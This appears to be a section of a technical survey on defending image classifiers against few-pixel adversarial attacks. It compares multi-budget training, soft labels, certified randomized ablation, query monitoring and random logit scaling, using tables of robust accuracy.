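Networks trained on sPGD images are much more robust to sPGD than to Sparse-RS. Among the measured remedies, changing the training labels narrows this gap the most. On CIFAR-10, softer labels raised sAT's robust accuracy under Sparse-RS from 36.2% to 55.7%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 84.5% to 80.4%. Training on several budgets has so far been tested only against other kinds of attack. Certified defences hold against every search, but only for a small number of pixels. Defences that obstruct the search make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them.

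### Training on several budgets

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a network against more than one budget. Both attack every training picture once per budget, but they combine the resulting losses differently. With L₁ and L₂ as the highest losses found under two budgets, the aims are:

worst case: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max(L₁, L₂)

average: min over θ of the average over (x, y) of (L₁ + L₂)/2

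Suppose the loss on a frog picture is 0.4 after an ℓ∞ attack and 2.0 after an ℓ2 attack. The worst-case version trains only on the ℓ2 picture, while the average version trains on both, with an average loss of 1.2. The average version may leave the loss high under one budget if it is low under the other. Both versions need twice as many attacks as training on a single budget, and neither can remove a conflict between budgets like the one in Tramèr and Boneh's theoretical model.

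Later methods try to improve on this idea. Multi Steepest Descent (MSD) builds a single attack by trying a step under each budget and keeping the one that raises the loss most. E-AT saves time by choosing a budget at random. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate copy of the network for each budget and keeps a running average of the copies' weights. After the first 75 of 120 epochs, the copies restart from this average every five epochs. The final network is the average, so it is no larger than an ordinary one, but training must update two or three copies.

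The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training used ten-step PGD and testing used AutoAttack, both with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| E-AT | 72.7% | 35.0% | 55.7% |
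| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, also unaltered pictures | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

Averaging the losses gained four points against ℓ2 attacks and lost five against ℓ∞ attacks. The two-budget Generalist network did better than ℓ∞ training in all three columns, so its main drawback is the computation it requires. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved by 0.9 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 1.7 under ℓ2 attacks.

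Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score of 55.7% for the two-budget network, but this is the average of the two robust accuracies. The share of pictures that survive both attacks cannot exceed the lower figure, 46.2%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses the stricter measure, the share of pictures that survive all three of its attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). Its method combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each picture. On CIFAR-100, 18.2% of pictures survived all three attacks, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, the shares were 39.7% and 35.8%. *S2O* (2026) uses statistics of the network's weights to improve training, and reports that adding this technique to an earlier multi-budget method also improved results on this measure.

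None of these multi-budget tests includes a few-pixel search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested 17 networks against such searches, but none of those networks was trained on several budgets. The closest evidence is that networks trained on ℓ1 attacks alone resisted sAA far less well than sTRADES did, so adding ℓ1 attacks to the training mix is unlikely to be enough. Adding sPGD might teach the network to withstand sPGD but not Sparse-RS, as happened with sAT.

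Training on more budgets does not reliably help with other kinds of changes to an image. Wang and colleagues tested their ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with severe blur, noise and similar natural damage. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone classified 75.2% correctly, and the three-copy Generalist network classified 77.8% correctly. MSD reached only 45.8% and E-AT 36.8%.

### Training with more pixels than the attacker may change

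For sTRADES, letting the training attack change 120 pixels instead of 20 nearly doubled robust accuracy against 20-pixel attacks. This takes no extra time, because each step of sPGD needs one gradient computation however many pixels it changes.

The effect on unaltered pictures is harder to establish. One-step sAT networks misclassified many more of them as the limit rose, but those networks had all collapsed, so failed training may have contributed to the errors along with the larger limit. With twenty-step training, accuracy did not fall as the limit rose. Three sTRADES networks, trained for attacks on 10, 15 and 20 pixels, classified 89.8%, 90.3% and 89.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. An ordinary network reached 93.9%, so few-pixel training lowered accuracy by about four points at all three attack sizes.

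A network trained for a larger attack can do better against a smaller attack than one trained for the smaller attack. The sAT network trained for 15-pixel attacks had a robust accuracy of 37.6% when Sparse-RS changed 15 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a robust accuracy of 47.2% at 15 pixels for the sAT network trained for 20-pixel attacks. The second figure comes from only 1,000 images, but sampling error cannot explain a difference of almost ten points. Chance in training might explain it, because sAT is fairly unstable and each figure comes from a single network.

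### Softer labels and added noise

Soft labels and random noise, which kept one-step training from collapsing, also help when the training attack takes 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues added them to sAT and sTRADES and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels. The last column of the table shows the difference between robust accuracy under the projected version of the training attack and under Sparse-RS.

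| Training | Unaltered | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5% | 75.9% | 36.2% | 39.7 |
| sAT, soft labels | 80.4% | 75.1% | 55.7% | 19.4 |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 22.8 |
| sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 74.1% | 66.1% | 8.0 |
| One-step sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 1.8 |

On sAT, soft labels halved the gap by making the network more resistant to Sparse-RS. On sTRADES, they narrowed it mostly by lowering the score under sPGD. Part of that drop came from more errors on unaltered images, but sPGD also became better at finding adversarial examples. Testing with the training attack is then less misleading, although the network has gained little. Under CornerSearch, robust accuracy rose from 52.1% to 58.4% on sAT but fell from 69.9% to 66.3% on sTRADES.

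Whether soft labels are worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. They lower sAT's accuracy by 4.1 points on unaltered pictures and raise it by 19.5 points under Sparse-RS. If all errors count equally, soft labels reduce total errors once more than about 17% of pictures are attacked. For sTRADES, accuracy falls by 7.6 points on unaltered pictures and rises by 4.3 under attack, so more than about 64% of pictures would have to be attacked.

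The additions take little time. Training sAT took 5 hours and 16 minutes on one graphics processor, and soft labels added eight minutes. The training attack takes more time than the additions do, especially on bigger images. On ImageNet-100, soft labels and noise raised sAT's robust accuracy from 61.4% to 75.0% when Sparse-RS could change 200 pixels. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.2% to 83.0%, and training took 336 hours instead of 325. One-step training with the same additions took 44 hours.

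The main objection is that all these tests used scattered pixels. Plain sAT did badly against patches of the same total size. Zhong and colleagues left patches to future work, so the improved networks may have the same weakness.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's answer for a particular image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out that certificates give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound. A certificate for 20 pixels covers any attack that changes at most 20 pixels, including LocSearchAdv, Sparse-RS, patches and any future search.

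Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed such a defence in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. It classifies a picture in three steps:

1. Keep a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels, and replace all the others with a marker for "missing".
2. Ask a network trained on such incomplete pictures which class it sees.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new random choices, and return the most common answer.

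An attacker can influence only those votes in which at least one altered pixel was kept. If the picture has d pixels, the defence keeps k of them and the attacker alters r, the share of votes beyond the attacker's reach is

C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For a CIFAR-10 picture with d = 1,024, k = 20 and r = 20, the share is 67.2%, so the attacker can influence at most 32.8% of the votes. "Frog" needs more than 82.8% of the votes on the original picture for a certificate. If it receives 90%, it keeps at least 57.2% after any attack, which is still a majority. If it receives 80%, it might keep only 47.2%, so the proof fails, although a real attack might still not change the answer.

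The same formula shows that choosing k involves a compromise. The last column gives the largest attack that a certificate could cover if the vote on the original picture were unanimous.

| Pixels kept out of 1,024 | Votes beyond reach of a 20-pixel attack | Largest attack covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.2% | 34 pixels |
| 34 | 50.6% | 20 pixels |
| 75 | 21.5% | 9 pixels |

To certify anything against 20 altered pixels, the network must recognise the frog from at most 34 pixels, or about 3% of the picture. Using more pixels makes recognition easier but weakens the certificate. This majority vote cannot certify against 750 altered pixels, the limit in the 2016 experiments, because even if each vote used only one pixel, just 26.8% of the votes would be safe.

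Levine and Feizi certified more than half of their MNIST test images against changes to any 8 pixels, and on ImageNet the median certificate covered 16 pixels. Actual attacks on MNIST needed a median of 31 pixels to fool the classifier, so the certificates are cautious. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell by about 2.3 points. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) sharpened the calculation and extended it to the top few answers. On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the true class stayed among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker changed any five pixels, which is a weaker goal than keeping it in first place.

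These limits are small compared with the 20 to 100 pixels that attacks usually change in tests. The defence also needs thousands of network evaluations to classify each image, which would be slow for a service that handles many.

### Monitoring the queries

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggested that network owners look for suspicious sequences of queries. A monitor can store compact summaries of each user's recent pictures, compare every new picture with those summaries, and block the user after too many near-copies. Few-pixel searches are a natural target because they submit many nearly identical images. In its first round on a CIFAR-10 picture, LocSearchAdv submits 102 test images that each differ from the original in one pixel. With a limit of 20 pixels, any two images that Sparse-RS submits for the same picture share at least 984 of their 1,024 pixels.

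A monitor leaves the network's answers unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. It needs memory and time to compare queries, and it can block honest users, since successive frames of a video, like an attacker's queries, are nearly identical. A looser threshold reduces these false alarms but lets an attacker make more queries.

Monitoring makes attacks harder but does not make the classifier any better at recognising altered pictures, and attackers who know about the monitor have several ways round it. They can spread the queries over many accounts, or shift and slightly recolour each picture so that fewer pixels match. Altering the pictures this way makes the scores less reliable and slows the search, but does not stop it. An attacker can also search on a substitute network and submit only the finished picture, since some of LocSearchAdv's images also fooled similar networks. The monitor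 looks for sequences of related queries, so it would not detect a single submission.

### Altering the scores

Searches such as Sparse-RS compare the network's scores before and after each change. *Random Logit Scaling* describes a defence that disturbs this comparison by multiplying all the scores by a random positive number m, with a new m for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class does too. For any two classes, the ratio of the probabilities changes as follows:

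new ratio = (old ratio)ᵐ

Suppose the score for "frog" exceeds the next highest score by 2.0, and repainting a pixel would reduce this margin to 1.5. If m is 1 for the first query and 4 for the second, the observed margin rises from 2.0 to 6.0, and the search rejects a useful change. An unusually small m can also make a bad change look excellent. Later proposals then look worse by comparison, so the search can get stuck.

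The experiments tested this defence against BruSLe, the few-pixel attack from 2024, on ordinarily trained networks. They compared it with three older defences that add random noise to the picture, the signals inside the network or the final scores. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
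| None | 99.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise on the picture | 96.9% | 99.9% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise inside the network | 87.1% | 97.5% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Noise on the scores | 89.0% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 54.1% | 79.4% | 37.3% | 60.8% |

Scaling reduced the success rate more than noise did, but BruSLe still fooled the CIFAR-10 network on most pictures. The ImageNet figures are less precise because they come from only 200 pictures.

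Scaling does not lower accuracy, whereas the noise on the picture lowered the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 3.4 points. But scaling makes the reported probabilities less trustworthy. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. This matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor may act only on confident answers.

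An attacker who knows about the defence can send each picture several times and average the results. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this with Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget, with m between 0.5 and 1,000. The attack succeeded 36.3% of the time with one query per step, 42.5% with ten and 73.2% with a hundred. With a hundred, successful attacks took about 2,000 queries on average, well below the 10,000 allowed in the main experiments. However, a monitor would easily notice the repeated queries, so monitoring and random scaling could support each other. No test combined averaging with a few-pixel attack.

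Averaging may not be necessary. If the scores for frog, cat and dog are 4, 2 and 0, multiplying them by m = 0.5 gives 2, 1 and 0, and multiplying them by m = 5 gives 20, 10 and 0. In every case, the frog's lead over the cat is half its lead over the dog. A search could therefore divide the margin by the spread of all the scores, which cancels m, and continue almost as if there were no defence. The experiments did not include this attack. It should work when the service returns the scaled scores, as in the experiments, but rounded probabilities would hide much of the information.

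Defences that distort the scores in a fixed way have also proved vulnerable. One such defence, AAA, alters the scores so that an attack's progress sometimes looks like failure, which limited Square Attack to a success rate of 45.8% on a CIFAR-10 network. *Random Logit Scaling* presents an attack that reverses its goal whenever it goes ten steps without progress. This raised the success rate to 81.4%, but the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

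Scaling the scores does not affect attacks that use only the predicted class, though these usually need far more queries. An attacker with a copy of the network can ignore the altered scores and compute gradients directly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that projected sPGD with 10 pixels left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0.2%, and scaling the scores would not have changed that figure.
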